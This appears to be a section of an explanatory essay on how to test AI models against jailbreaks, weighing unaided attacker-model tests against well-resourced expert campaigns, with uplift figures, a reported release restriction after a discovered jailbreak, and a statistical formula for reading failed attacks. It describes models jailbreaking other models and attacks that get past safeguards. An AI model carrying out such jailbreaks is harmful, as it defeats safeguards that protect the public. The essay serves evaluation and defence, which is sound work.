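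Good answers from a model can help people substantially. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. For example, if 20% would succeed with the internet alone, about 54% would succeed with a model. Someone who can write a protocol may still be unable to carry it out, and the institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to follow.

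### The best case for unaided tests: novices

A novice has no list of proven strategies, no archive of failed attempts, and no knowledge of how the target's safeguards work. An unaided test withholds the same things from the attacking model. If that model can still supply the missing skill after a one-sentence request, the novice becomes more dangerous without learning anything. An unaided test measures this increase in danger directly, whereas the result of a test that provides an expert's strategies also includes the expert's contribution.

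The time an expert needs to jailbreak a target can't be used to estimate how long a novice would need. A target that takes an expert seven hours might take a novice several weeks, or the novice might give up after ten minutes. The expert's time could become much less relevant if novices can use a model that jailbreaks the target unaided. To find out when that starts to happen, developers could run unaided tests of each new attacker model against the same targets.

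The weakest part of this case is the assumption that novices work unaided. Real novices can search the web, copy a jailbreak from a forum or ask someone who knows more. FAR.AI says that a person could find the building blocks of some of its successful attacks in about 15 minutes. A test of an unaided attacker doesn't represent a novice who does that search, or a chatbot with a search tool.

So far, published results give little sign that a one-sentence request is enough for a model to jailbreak another. Hagendorff and colleagues thought that attackers needed more than a brief instruction, though they were using models from 2025. The argument for unaided tests holds even if scores are low now, and it would be strongest if they then began to rise, because the earlier results would show how quickly the barrier for novices was falling.

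### The best case for well-resourced tests: release decisions

Someone deciding whether to release a model has to consider the most capable adversaries likely to attack it, and anyone they might share their methods with. If one expert publishes a universal jailbreak, thousands of novices can use it. An average success rate for novices working alone would not reflect this risk.

A single discovery can also change a release decision. In June 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were US citizens. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the order reportedly followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak that let the model search for cyber vulnerabilities. The government was evidently concerned with what a capable organisation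 had managed to do, regardless of what a typical user could achieve.

Developers already search for jailbreaks on a far larger scale than unaided tests do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety report describes more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single GPU, alongside work by human experts. OpenAI also notes that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards are meant to stop an attacker at several of them. A test of one conversation with a bare model examines only a small part of that system.

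The statistical case is about what a failed attack can prove. Kaur compares how often an attack succeeds against an unsafe model, q₁, with how often it succeeds against an acceptably safe one, q₀. When the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

A well-resourced campaign might match the earlier example, with a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model (q₁) and a 10% chance against a safe one (q₀). Its failure would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If an unaided attacker's chances were 10% and 1%, its failure would cut the odds by only about 9%, and it would take about 23 independent failures to lower them as much as one failed well-resourced campaign.

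To use the formula, testers need q₁, which they can estimate by attacking a model they know is unsafe. Kaur points out that laboratories often have such a model but almost never report the result. Without that result, even an expensive failed attack is hard to interpret. Kaur also argues that a campaign in which each message depends on the last is one trial. An unaided attacker that sends ten messages in an unsuccessful conversation has therefore failed once, not ten times.

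By the same reasoning, a successful unaided jailbreak can inform release decisions. In the example above, it would multiply the odds that the model was unsafe by ten, compared with nine for a well-resourced jailbreak. If an attacker with no help can get dangerous material past all the safeguards, a developer has little reason to wait for the experts before fixing the problem.
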